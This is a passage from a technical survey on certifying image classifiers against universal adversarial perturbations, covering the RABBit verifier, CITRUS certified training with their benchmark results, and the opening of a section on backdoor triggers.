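On IBPSmall for CIFAR-10, more than half of the 22-point gain comes from tuning each image's slopes separately. The fixed rule works poorly on these networks. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, which is equivalent to bounding an undecided ReLU by two horizontal lines, at 0 and u. IBP training adjusts the weights to give good margins under these bounds, whose lower line has slope 0. When u ≥ |l|, the fixed rule instead uses a lower line of slope 1, which falls as low as l.

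The resulting loss can be large. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) verified an IBP-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3. Interval bounds certified 89% of the images, while CROWN, which is usually much more accurate, certified 35%. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to the slopes and proved that CROWN is never looser than interval bounds if every undecided ReLU gets a lower line of slope 0. On an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network, a faster variant of CROWN certified no images with the usual slopes and about 30% with slope 0.

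The 17% for IBPSmall is therefore a weak baseline. Individually tuned slopes give 29%, which the mixed-integer program doesn't improve, and joint tuning adds 10 points to that. Over all 14 networks, the average gain from joint tuning is just under 5 points, slightly less than half of RACoon's total lead over the input-layer formulation.

Any slope tuning can recover less precision in a naturally trained network. Lyu and colleagues found that more than 95% of the neurons in such a network were undecided, whereas most neurons in an IBP-trained network were always off. With so many undecided neurons, much of the lost precision probably comes from the upper lines, which RACoon can't adjust.

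Joint tuning makes the largest difference on the COLT-trained MNIST network, 13 points over individually tuned slopes in the same program. Interval training doesn't explain this gain, but the number of uncertified images may be part of the reason. The per-input verifier leaves about six of the 20 images uncertified on that network, so RACoon can tune nearly all of them together. On the naturally trained MNIST network, the verifier leaves about twelve uncertified, and half of them keep their original bounds.

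## RABBit: splitting cases across executions

RACoon can adjust only the lower line of a ReLU, so it can't recover accuracy lost to the upper line. RABBit, which Suresh and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, makes selected ReLUs exact by splitting the problem into cases. Per-input verifiers already split problems this way. One of them, α,β-CROWN, combines slope tuning with branch and bound, but it handles each input separately, so it can't prove that two inputs need different perturbations. RABBit builds on α,β-CROWN and adds two procedures. Strong bounding splits the neurons of several executions together to prove that no common perturbation exists. Strong branching splits one execution at a time to improve its linear bounds. A mixed-integer program then combines the results.

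### Strong bounding

For a subset S of n inputs, strong bounding places n copies of the network side by side, one per input. A split fixes one neuron in one copy as on or off. The same neuron stays undecided in the other copies, since it may be on for one input and off for another. RABBit chooses the next neurons to split by adapting BaBSR, a scoring rule from per-input verification that estimates how much each split would improve the bound.

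Each case then covers only part of the ε-ball. If the case fixes a neuron with input z as on, it contains only perturbations with z ≥ 0. But the closed formula for the minimum of a linear function minimizes over the whole ball, including perturbations outside the case. RABBit corrects for this with multipliers β ≥ 0. For a neuron that is on, it subtracts βz from the bound. Inside the case this can only lower the bound, so the bound stays valid. Outside the case z is negative, so the subtraction raises the bound, and perturbations there no longer lower the minimum. For a neuron that is off, RABBit adds βz instead.

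With these multipliers, the joint bound for a case has the same form as RACoon's:

G = Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ(α, β) − ε‖Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ(α, β)‖₁

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the coefficients and the constant of input i's linear bound, which now depend on the slopes α and the multipliers β. The weights λ express the shared perturbation, as before. RABBit runs 20 steps of Adam on each case and adjusts all three sets of parameters together. If G reaches zero or more in every case, no single δ flips all n inputs, because a common perturbation would have to lie in one of the cases. (Suresh and colleagues count a tie as correct, so zero is enough.)

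The pair of inputs that illustrated RACoon shows what β does. Their margins were ReLU(2δ + 1) − δ − 0.6 and 1.5 + 2δ, with δ between −1 and 1. Split on the ReLU:

- **On.** Here δ ≥ −0.5 and the first margin is 0.4 + δ. Without β, the verifier would still consider δ = −1, where the two functions are −0.6 and −0.5, and the proof would fail. With β = 1.5, the first bound becomes 0.4 + δ − 1.5(2δ + 1) = −1.1 − 2δ. Its average with 1.5 + 2δ is 0.2 at every δ, so G = 0.2.
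- **Off.** Here δ ≤ −0.5 and the first margin is −0.6 − δ. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 cancel the coefficients and give G = 0.1 with no multiplier.

RACoon could already prove this pair by choosing slope 0. A harder test is the network on which the input-layer formulation, RaVeN and RACoon all failed, with margins 1.4 − ReLU(1 + 2δ) for x₁ and 1.4 − ReLU(1 − 2δ) for x₂. Suppose we split on the ReLU in the first execution. If it is off, the first margin is 1.4 and x₁ is safe. If it is on, the first margin is exactly 0.4 − 2δ, and the second keeps its linear bound, −0.1 + 1.5δ. Weighting these by 3/7 and 4/7 cancels the δ terms and leaves G = 0.8/7, or about 0.11. One split therefore proves that no single perturbation breaks both inputs, even though the other ReLU is still bounded by two lines.

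### Why joint splitting runs out of cases

Splitting several executions together is slow because the verifier has to combine every case of one execution with every case of the others. If it has time for m cases and spreads its splits evenly over n executions, each execution gets only about m^(1/n) cases, whereas each gets m/n if the verifier splits them separately.

With time for 4,096 cases, the difference looks like this:

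| Executions n | Cases each, split together | Cases each, split separately |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 16 | 1,365 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,024 |

Eight cases amount to three rounds of splitting per image, and 1,024 amount to ten. Real networks have thousands of neurons, so a few rounds may change little. The estimate assumes that splits are spread evenly across executions, and the scoring rule may work better by concentrating them on one.

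Another limitation of strong bounding is that it only proves a particular group of images has no common perturbation. It doesn't directly determine how many images in a batch a single δ can flip. That count comes from the mixed-integer program, which uses linear bounds that hold over the whole ball. But strong bounding produces a different set of linear bounds for every case, far too many to put into the program.

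### Strong branching

Strong branching splits each execution separately and keeps the number of linear bounds fixed. It starts from a bound a·δ + b that RACoon has tuned for a group of inputs, keeps the coefficients a fixed, and raises the constant b. RACoon chose those coefficients jointly, so they already reflect the conflict between the inputs, even though each split involves only one input.

For fixed a, the best possible constant is the minimum over the ε-ball of margin(δ) − a·δ. Finding it exactly would take too long, so RABBit bounds it from below by splitting the ReLUs of that execution. Suppose that in one case the margin has the linear bound a′·δ + b′, where α and β again determine a′ and b′. The difference from a·δ is then at least (a′ − a)·δ + b′, whose minimum over the ball is

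b′ − ε‖a′ − a‖₁

RABBit tunes α and β to raise this value in each case and takes the lowest value across all cases as the new constant. It can stop splitting at any time. The program stays the same size because the new constant replaces the old one.

For example, the margin 0.4 + ReLU(2δ + 1) − ReLU(2δ), with δ between −1 and 1, never falls below 0.4. Without splitting, the best slope for the first ReLU is 0.5, which gives a constant lower bound of −0.1. Splitting on the second ReLU gives two cases. When it is off, the margin is at least 0.4. When it is on, δ ≥ 0, so the first ReLU is also on and the margin is 1.4. Splitting therefore raises the bound from −0.1 to 0.4, which certifies the input against every δ in the ball.

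The pair x₁ and x₂ needs strong bounding, though, because strong branching would not help. The margin of x₁ is 1.4 at δ = −1 and −1.6 at δ = 1, so a straight line below both values is at most −0.1 at the midpoint, δ = 0. The same is true for x₂, so the program would always accept δ = 0 as a perturbation that may flip both inputs, however many linear bounds it received.

### Combining the results in one program

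Let I be the set of inputs in the batch that no per-input proof has certified. As in the input-layer formulation, the variable qᵢ is 1 if input i stays correct and 0 if it may flip. RABBit solves

minimise (1/k) · [(k − |I|) + sum of qᵢ over i in I]

where k − |I| counts the inputs already certified. The linear bounds restrict q as before, with the better constants from strong branching. For each subset S that strong bounding has proved free of a common perturbation, RABBit adds the constraint

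sum of qᵢ over i in S ≥ 1

because at least one input in S stays correct at every δ. The constraint uses variables that the program already has. For x₁ and x₂, it reads q₁ + q₂ ≥ 1 and gives the true worst-case accuracy of 1/2.

In the three-input example, the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} have no common perturbation, as RACoon's joint bound showed, so the constraints are

- q₁ + q₂ ≥ 1
- q₂ + q₃ ≥ 1

The optimal solution sets q₂ = 1 and the other two variables to 0, which gives the correct minimum of 1/3. The program finds this without using δ. The pair {1, 3} gets no constraint because it has a common perturbation.

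If no δ flips both inputs of a pair, no δ flips a larger group that contains the pair, so a constraint on the larger group would be redundant. Larger groups matter when each pair in the group has a δ that flips both inputs, but no single δ flips the whole group. This can happen once δ has two or more entries. With two entries, the sets of δ that flip each of three inputs are regions in a plane, and these can overlap pairwise without all three sharing a point. Then only a constraint on all three inputs rules out flipping them together.

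### The order of the search

RABBit first runs RACoon. It then ranks the uncertified images as RACoon does but selects more of them, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 24 for MNIST. RABBit runs strong branching on these images one at a time. For each image, it takes the coefficients from the groups in which RACoon came closest to ruling out a common perturbation. Some images drop out at this stage because their improved bounds certify them.

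RABBit then ranks the remaining images again and spends the rest of its time on strong bounding. It starts with the subsets on which RACoon obtained the highest joint bound. Whenever it rules out another subset, it adds the constraint and solves the program again in a separate thread while the search continues. It reports the highest certified accuracy it finds.

The time limit matters more on MNIST. Ten images have 1,023 non-empty subsets, whereas 24 images have almost 17 million.

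### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Suresh and colleagues tested nine networks on ten random batches of 50 images each, leaving out images the network misclassifies without a perturbation. Each verifier had up to 50 minutes per batch, or one minute per image. The table gives the average certified UAP accuracy for RACoon, for each half of RABBit alone, and for the full method. SABR is a certified training method, and CITRUS is Xu and Singh's method of training for shared perturbations.

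| Dataset | Network | Training | ε | RACoon % | Strong bounding % | Strong branching % | RABBit % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall | Natural | 1/255 | 45.4 | 63.8 | 63.2 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall | DiffAI | 5/255 | 51.6 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall | SABR | 2/255 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall | CITRUS | 2/255 | 78.8 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
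| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | DiffAI | 2/255 | 54.8 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | Natural | 0.07 | 60.6 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | DiffAI | 0.13 | 58.4 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | SABR | 0.15 | 45.8 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | CITRUS | 0.15 | 44.6 | 74.0 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

RABBit certifies more than RACoon on every network, by 5 to 30 points and by nearly 16 on average. It uses far more computing time, but extra time wouldn't help RACoon, which doesn't split cases. Most of RABBit's lead comes from case splitting itself, since per-input verifiers that split cases trail it by only 0.6 to 4.8 points.

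The two halves perform almost equally well, never differing by more than 0.8 points, or four images out of 500, so we can't tell from the table which is better. Strong bounding is slightly ahead on five networks and strong branching on two. Combining them improves on the better half by 0.2 to 1.6 points, with the largest gain on the naturally trained CIFAR-10 network.

The percentages for CIFAR-10 look high partly because they exclude misclassified images. The naturally trained network classifies only 62.9% of clean images correctly, so a certificate of 65.4% covers about 41% of all images. For the CITRUS-trained network, the share is about 53%.

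RaVeN can't handle batches of 50, so Suresh and colleagues compared it with RABBit on batches of five:

| Dataset | Training | ε | RaVeN % | RACoon % | RABBit % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DiffAI | 0.13 | 66 | 63 | 82 |
| MNIST | SABR | 0.15 | 51 | 50 | 66 |
| MNIST | CITRUS | 0.14 | 82 | 80 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10 | SABR | 4/255 | 48 | 48 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10 | CITRUS | 2/255 | 79 | 78 | 82 |

RaVeN tracks differences between executions at every layer, but it beats RACoon by at most 3 points here. RABBit has no difference constraints and still beats RaVeN by 3 to 16 points. On these networks, splitting cases evidently helps more than relating the hidden layers. No published UAP verifier does both.

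RABBit can also certify top-2 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class has one of the two highest scores. On the DiffAI-trained MNIST network, it certified 91%, compared with 89% for α,β-CROWN and 84% for RACoon.

### The joint bound, and the effect of time, ε and batch size

Certified accuracy changes only when a proof succeeds, so it doesn't reflect smaller improvements. Suresh and colleagues therefore also measured the joint bound, which must reach zero to rule out a common perturbation. For each of four networks, they selected 30 executions at random and compared strong bounding with RACoon, which relates the executions without splitting, and α,β-CROWN, which splits but treats each execution separately.

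| Network | Improvement over RACoon | Improvement over α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 108.7% | 102.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CITRUS | 77.9% | 86.9% |
| MNIST, DiffAI | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| MNIST, CITRUS | 40.8% | 37.1% |

If these percentages are relative to the size of the old bound, an improvement of 100% would raise a negative bound to zero. An average of 108.7% would then mean that many proofs succeed, but it doesn't give the number, because one large improvement can offset several small ones. On average, neither splitting nor joint tuning alone improves the bound nearly as much as the two combined. The 95% confidence interval for the largest average is 93.9% to 126.1%.

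RABBit's lead in certified accuracy doesn't depend on the 50-minute limit. On three CIFAR-10 networks, it was ahead of α,β-CROWN at every point in time. To make the comparison fair, Suresh and colleagues first used the same faster verifier to remove the easy images for both methods. On two of these networks, RABBit also led at all five values of ε tested, by up to 4.8 points.

Certified accuracy rose with batch size, and RABBit certified higher accuracy than both RACoon and α,β-CROWN at every batch size tested. The rise is consistent with the earlier proof that expected worst-case UAP accuracy never falls as the batch grows, although certified accuracy could still fall if the verifier ran out of time.

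### Why RABBit is incomplete

In principle, strong bounding could give an exact answer. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed, all the margins in that case are exact linear functions, and the best multipliers account fully for the boundaries of the case. With enough splits, the verifier could therefore decide whether a common perturbation exists for any subset. If it did this for all subsets, the constraints would allow q = 0 only for a group of inputs that a single δ flips, and the program's minimum would be the true worst-case UAP accuracy.

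RABBit does much less than this. A batch of 50 has about 10¹⁵ subsets, and n copies of a network with N undecided ReLUs each can have up to 2^(nN) cases. RABBit applies strong bounding only to subsets of the 10 or 24 selected images, so it would be incomplete even with unlimited time. For conflicts that involve other images, it has only the linear bounds, which can miss a conflict however tight they are, as with the pair x₁ and x₂.

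Suresh and colleagues say that RABBit, like other deterministic verifiers, doesn't scale to deep networks trained on datasets as large as ImageNet. The largest network they tested has seven layers and 2.5 million parameters. An ImageNet classifier usually takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have about 49 times as many input values as CIFAR-10 images. Each image also has 999 rival classes instead of nine. Deeper networks accumulate more error in the linear bounds, so the verifier would need more splits, and each case would take longer to bound.

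### Relational verifiers since RABBit

Later work has mostly turned to global robustness. Fukuda and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no relational verifier other than RABBit that used branch and bound. They tested SABRE, their method of splitting on the sign of a difference, against a baseline that splits on single ReLUs, as RABBit does. These are the numbers of problems that each solved beyond those RaVeN could solve:

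| Benchmark | Splitting single ReLUs | Splitting differences |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 23 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 6 | 27 |
| Traffic signs | 24 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 28 | 23 |

The baseline copies only RABBit's way of splitting, so the comparison doesn't test RABBit itself. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to that network's many undecided ReLUs, each of which contributes little to the final bound.

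The choice of neuron mattered a lot. SABRE solved 116 additional problems when it picked differences to split at random, instead of 204. Unlike ReLU splitting, SABRE's method would stay incomplete even with unlimited time, because knowing which of two values is larger doesn't determine whether either ReLU is on. Fukuda and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of split in future work. This might also suit the deeper layers in UAP problems.

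*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) extends difference tracking to larger networks than earlier methods for the same property could handle. A zonotope is the set of points that can be reached from a centre by moving a limited amount along each of a list of directions. The paper's tool, TwoSafe, passes three zonotopes through the network together, one for each of the two executions and one for their difference. All three use the same directions, which preserves the connection between the executions, much as RaVeN's difference bounds do.

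TwoSafe proves that two similar inputs get the same class whenever the network is confident about both. The previous method for this kind of property handled networks with 15 ReLUs, while TwoSafe handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs and up to 561 input values. These networks are much smaller than the ones RABBit certifies, but the proof covers all inputs in a region rather than 50 given images. TwoSafe doesn't bound UAP accuracy, because it doesn't compute how many inputs one δ can flip.

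RABBit therefore appears to be the most accurate published verifier for the k-UAP problem as of late 2026. α,β-CROWN, the per-input verifier RABBit builds on, has kept improving. It placed first among 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It now includes cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the bounds of a case without further splits, and it can split on activation functions other than the ReLU. A version of RABBit built on the current release might certify more, but nobody has reported testing one.

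The 2026 competition also introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the standard file format for verification problems. It can express properties that involve several runs of the same network, which should make it easier to compare relational verifiers on the same problems. The old version couldn't, so a k-UAP problem needed its own code.

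## CITRUS: training networks to be certifiable against shared perturbations

Every verifier so far takes the network as given, but how much it can certify depends heavily on the network's training. Certified training adjusts the weights so that a verifier can later prove more about the network. Xu and Singh presented the first certified training method for UAPs, CITRUS (Cross-Input certified TRaining for Universal perturbationS), at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2024. Earlier methods train against per-input perturbations and lower the network's standard accuracy (its accuracy on unperturbed images). Xu and Singh tried to reduce this drop by training only against perturbations that several inputs share.

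### Two training goals

Training minimises a loss. For an input with one rival class, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which is near 0 for a large positive margin and grows as the margin becomes negative. (With several rivals, a sum of such exponentials replaces the single one.) Per-input robust training looks for weights that minimise

average over inputs of [max over δ of the loss at x + δ]

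and universal training looks for weights that minimise

max over δ of [average over inputs of the loss at x + δ]

The universal loss is never the larger of the two, for the same reason that worst-case UAP accuracy is never below per-input robustness.

The three-input example had the margins 0.5 + δ, 0.5 − δ and 0.2 + 0.5δ, with δ between −1 and 1. If each input gets its own worst δ, the losses are 0.974, 0.974 and 0.854, averaging 0.934. The worst shared perturbation is δ = −1, which gives the second input a loss of only 0.201 and lowers the average to 0.677.

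Per-input training puts as much weight on the second input as on the first, but protecting the second input doesn't improve worst-case accuracy against a shared perturbation. Even if the second input could never flip, δ = −1 would still flip the other two, so the worst-case UAP accuracy would stay at 1/3. Making the third input safe would raise it to 2/3.

The universal loss is harder to compute because the maximum no longer splits into one small problem per input. An attack can find a δ with a high average loss, but that loss is only a lower bound on the maximum. Xu and Singh wanted an upper bound that is fast enough to compute at every training step.

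### k-common perturbations

A perturbation in the ε-ball is k-common for a set of inputs if it flips at least k of them. Write C(k) for the set of all k-common perturbations. In the example,

- C(1) runs from −1 to −0.4 and from 0.5 to 1,
- C(2) runs from −1 to −0.5,
- C(3) is empty.

Let u* be the perturbation with the highest average loss, and let κ* be the number of inputs it flips. Let E(k) be the average over all inputs of the highest loss that each one has anywhere in C(k). Theorem 1 of Xu and Singh states that

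max over δ of the average loss ≤ E(κ*) ≤ E(κ* − 1) ≤ … ≤ E(1)

Since u* flips κ* inputs, it belongs to C(κ*), so each input's loss at u* is at most its highest loss in that set. This proves the first inequality. The others hold because a perturbation that flips k inputs also flips k − 1, so the sets grow as k falls, and a maximum over a larger set can't be smaller.

In the example, where κ* is 2, E(1) is 0.934, as high as the per-input loss, and E(2) is 0.714, close to the universal loss of 0.677. The tightest bound uses k = κ*, but computing κ* would require finding u* first. Xu and Singh use k = 2 instead and apply it to one small training batch at a time.

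### Training on the other inputs' perturbations

Finding C(2) also takes too much computation, because it requires intersecting the sets of perturbations that flip each input. Theorem 2 avoids the intersection by showing that, for any input x₀ in the batch, the highest loss over C(2) is at most the highest loss over the perturbations that flip at least one *other* input.

This follows directly from the definition. A perturbation that flips two inputs must flip at least one besides x₀, so C(2) lies inside the larger set. (Xu and Singh's own proof also assumes that a perturbation that flips an input always has a higher loss there than one that doesn't, but the inequality holds without this.)

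The table compares the losses in the example.

| Perturbations considered | First | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst shared δ | 0.974 | 0.201 | 0.854 | 0.677 |
| C(2) | 0.974 | 0.313 | 0.854 | 0.714 |
| Those that flip another input | 0.974 | 0.341 | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| Own worst δ | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.854 | 0.934 |

The first and third inputs can each be flipped by the other's perturbations, so their losses don't change. Only the second input's loss falls, because no perturbation that flips another input also flips it.

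### Interval bounds and small boxes

To turn Theorem 2 into a training loss, CITRUS borrows two techniques from per-input training. The first is interval bound propagation (IBP), which bounds each neuron's value with an interval. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), an affine layer with weight matrix W multiplies the intervals' centres by W and their radii by |W|, the matrix of absolute values of W's entries. A ReLU layer then applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval. At the output, the lower bound on the correct class's score minus the upper bound on a rival's score gives a lower bound on the margin between them. The IBP loss is the usual loss computed from these margin bounds.

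IBP keeps only a range for each neuron, so it loses the relations between neurons and its bounds are usually loose. Training with IBP still produces better networks than training with tighter bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to IBP's smoothness and continuity, which make the loss easier to minimise.

SABR (Müller et al., 2023) reduces the error by shrinking the box. It runs an attack to find a damaging perturbation for the input, then applies IBP only to a box of radius τ < ε around the perturbed input. The attack may change each entry by at most ε − τ, which keeps the whole box inside the ε-ball.

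CITRUS uses the same small boxes but swaps the perturbations between inputs. For each batch, it

1. runs a 20-step gradient attack on every input xⱼ to find a perturbation vⱼ,
2. places a box of radius τ around xᵢ + vⱼ for every pair of different inputs i and j,
3. adds up the IBP losses of all these boxes and updates the weights.

The loss for input i is therefore

sum over j ≠ i of the IBP loss on the box of radius τ around xᵢ + vⱼ

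CITRUS trains each input on the perturbations computed for the other inputs in its batch, never on its own. A batch of five images, the size Xu and Singh use, therefore has 20 boxes, where SABR would have five.

### Why this regularises less

Robust training makes a network respond less to small changes in its input, which also limits how well it can fit the clean images. Xu and Singh call this effect regularisation. It is strongest when the network trains on an image with that image's own perturbation, which the attack computes to do as much damage as possible to that image. Another image's perturbation often does little damage, in which case its box adds almost nothing to the loss.

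In the last epoch (pass through the data) of training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the loss from an image's own box was far higher than the combined loss from the four other boxes. Most of that combined loss came from a single box, as one would expect if only some pairs of images share a weakness.

An ablation supports this explanation. Adding each image's own box to the CITRUS loss lowered standard accuracy from 63.12% to 50.24% and raised certified UAP accuracy only from 39.88% to 40.06%. With the extra boxes, the network performed much like one trained with SABR, so nearly all the difference between the two methods comes from leaving out those boxes.

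Batch size also matters because it determines how many other images' perturbations each image is trained against. With two images per batch, there is only one, and certified accuracy was low. Certified accuracy rose quickly as the batch grew and then levelled off, while standard accuracy tended to fall. In a very large batch, almost any perturbation that fools the network on one image would probably also fool it on another, so CITRUS would come close to per-input training. Enlarging the boxes from 0.3ε to 0.9ε also tended to raise certified accuracy and lower standard accuracy.

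### Two gaps in the argument

The bound with k = 2 requires κ* ≥ 2, so the worst perturbation must flip at least two inputs. Xu and Singh argue only that κ* ≥ 1 is a safe assumption, since no current method removes every per-input perturbation. They say that if κ* is 1, a perturbation that hurts several inputs probably doesn't exist and training has succeeded.

That is reasonable for a whole dataset, where a harmful δ flips thousands of images, but less so for a batch of five. A perturbation that flips 10% of all images flips two or more in a random batch only about 8% of the time. When it flips an image, there is usually no other image in the batch whose perturbation would expose the weakness. On an MNIST network already trained with CITRUS, the certificate at ε = 0.1 was 98.41% for sets of five test images, so in at least 96% of those sets no δ flips two images, and the condition almost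 never holds. The algorithm can still train the network because it uses the most damaging perturbation it finds for each image, whether or not that perturbation flips the image.

The small boxes leave a second gap. In the three-input example with ε = 1 and τ = 0.1, the attacks on the first and third inputs both return −0.9, so the second input trains on boxes from −1 to −0.8. Its highest loss there is 0.241. The perturbations that flip another input extend to −0.4, where the second input's loss is 0.341, but the boxes stop at −0.8. CITRUS adds the losses of its boxes instead of taking the highest, which may compensate for the missed perturbations but isn't guaranteed to.

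A low CITRUS loss therefore does not guarantee robustness, which can be certified only by running a verifier on the trained network. The same is true of SABR. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that all the best current methods for per-input training combine attacks with IBP, and that their losses are also unsound.

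### Results against earlier certified training

Xu and Singh trained seven-layer convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They verified the networks with RACoon on sets of five images and averaged the results over the full test sets. The table gives standard accuracy, then certified UAP accuracy, both as percentages of all test images. TAPS is a per-input method that passes intervals through the first part of the network and attacks the rest.

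| Dataset | ε | IBP | SABR | TAPS | CITRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.84 / 98.12 | 99.23 / 98.37 | 99.19 / 98.65 | 99.27 / 98.41 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.67 / 94.76 | 98.75 / 95.37 | 98.53 / 95.24 | 99.04 / 95.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 66.84 / 59.41 | 79.24 / 65.38 | 79.76 / 66.62 | 83.45 / 66.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 48.94 / 39.05 | 52.38 / 41.57 | 52.82 / 40.90 | 63.12 / 39.88 |
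| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 25.92 / 18.50 | 28.85 / 21.53 | 28.98 / 24.71 | 35.62 / 26.27 |

CITRUS has the highest standard accuracy in every row. Its lead over the best earlier method is below 0.3 points on MNIST, where there is little room to improve, and reaches 10.3 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its certified accuracy is close to that of the best earlier method, at most 1.56 points higher in three rows and at most 1.69 points lower in two. There are no figures for repeated training runs, so leads of a few tenths of a point don't establish a ranking.

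At 8/255, CITRUS correctly classifies almost 11 more clean images in every hundred than SABR, but certifies about two fewer. This tradeoff is worthwhile if attacks are rare, but not if the certificate is the reason for using the network. Xu and Singh warn that a UAP certificate could give a false sense of security where an attacker can tailor a perturbation to each input.

CITRUS is slow to train. On one desktop graphics card, it took 1,185 minutes for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about five times as long as SABR's 238, and 3,583 minutes (two and a half days) for TinyImageNet. The number of boxes per batch grows with the square of the batch size, but larger batches mean fewer batches, so the time for one pass through the data grows only in proportion to batch size.

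### Results against universal adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues introduced universal adversarial training, which approximates the same training goal from below. It alternates between updating the weights and updating one shared perturbation to attack the network. Benz and colleagues later gave each class its own perturbation, because a UAP doesn't damage all classes equally. Xu and Singh compared CITRUS with both methods, and with ordinary adversarial training, which attacks each image separately, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

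| Training | Standard % | Certified UAP % |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, per input | 87.25 | 0.0 |
| Universal adversarial | 94.28 | 0.87 |
| Universal adversarial, per class | 94.91 | 1.51 |
| CITRUS | 63.12 | 39.88 |

(In their introduction, Xu and Singh give the CITRUS figure in this comparison as 35.62%. This seems to be a slip, since 35.62% is its standard accuracy on TinyImageNet.)

The second-best network's true worst-case UAP accuracy may be far above the certified 1.51%, because RACoon's linear bounds are loose on networks not trained to be certifiable. CITRUS raises certified worst-case UAP accuracy by 38 points but lowers standard accuracy by nearly 32 points.

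### CITRUS and SABR networks under stronger verifiers

Suresh and colleagues' tests of RABBit included small CITRUS and SABR networks with 80,000 parameters each. The certified percentages below are for batches of 50 images that the network classifies correctly without perturbation. The per-input column shows the best result among five per-input verifiers.

| Dataset | ε | Training | Standard % | Per-input % | RACoon % | RABBit % |
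|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | SABR | 63.3 | 80.0 | 78.2 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CITRUS | 63.9 | 79.6 | 78.8 | 83.6 |
| MNIST | 0.15 | SABR | 97.9 | 60.2 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| MNIST | 0.15 | CITRUS | 98.5 | 73.0 | 44.6 | 74.6 |

On CIFAR-10 the two training methods are practically equal, since the difference of 0.4 points is two images out of 500. CITRUS's lead in standard accuracy is 0.6 points, compared with 4.2 for the larger networks at the same ε. A small network may lack the capacity to benefit from weaker regularisation.

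On MNIST, RABBit certifies 11 points more for CITRUS than for SABR, while RACoon certifies slightly more for SABR. The choice of verifier can therefore reverse the ranking of two training methods. Xu and Singh used RACoon throughout, so the small differences in certified accuracy between their networks might also change under RABBit.

Relational verification with RABBit gains no more on the CITRUS networks than on the SABR networks. It adds 1.6 points to the best per-input result for the CITRUS network on MNIST and 3.2 for the SABR network, and it adds 4.0 for both on CIFAR-10. This is surprising because CITRUS never trains an image on its own perturbation, so one would expect its networks to have many images that only a tailored perturbation can flip, which would give a relational verifier more to gain. Most of CITRUS's advantage on MNIST is ordinary per-input robustness. With only one network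 per method and dataset, this could be peculiar to the two MNIST networks, but it suggests that images share enough weaknesses for one image's perturbation to substitute for another's.

### Certified training since 2024

Per-input training has moved on from SABR to losses that mix an attack with interval bounds over the whole ε-ball. One of these, CC-IBP, uses a weighted average of the margin under attack and the margin's IBP lower bound:

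(1 − α) · margin under attack + α · IBP bound

This is adversarial training when α = 0 and IBP training when α = 1. De Palma adds a teacher, a network of the same design that is already adversarially trained. The new network must keep its last hidden layer close to the teacher's even when its input is perturbed, which gives it some of the teacher's accuracy.

AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, uses the teacher's output probabilities instead of its hidden layer. It trains the network to give the same probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one, and adds the IBP loss to keep the network verifiable. In a like-for-like comparison, this certified up to 5.4 points more than matching the hidden layer.

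De Palma's method and AD-CERT target per-input certificates, which also hold against shared perturbations. Comparing them with CITRUS on certified UAP accuracy would require running the same relational verifier on networks trained with each method.

No other certified training method for classifiers against UAPs appears to have followed CITRUS. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) proposes an empirical training defence. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) cites CITRUS but trains variational autoencoders, which compress inputs and reconstruct them. Swapping perturbations between images would also fit into the newer losses, since each already computes an attack for every image in the batch. Xu and Singh suggest trying bounds with k above 2, which would be tighter but need larger batches to remain valid.

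## Backdoor triggers treated as shared perturbations

An attacker who can alter the training data can choose a pattern and make the network learn it, instead of searching for a universal perturbation. In the best-known attack, BadNets, the attacker stamps a pattern (the trigger) on some training images and labels those images as a target class. The trained network works normally on clean images but assigns almost any stamped image to the target class. Pham and Sun (2022) note in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* that an attacker can also plant such a backdoor by editing the weights of a trained network.

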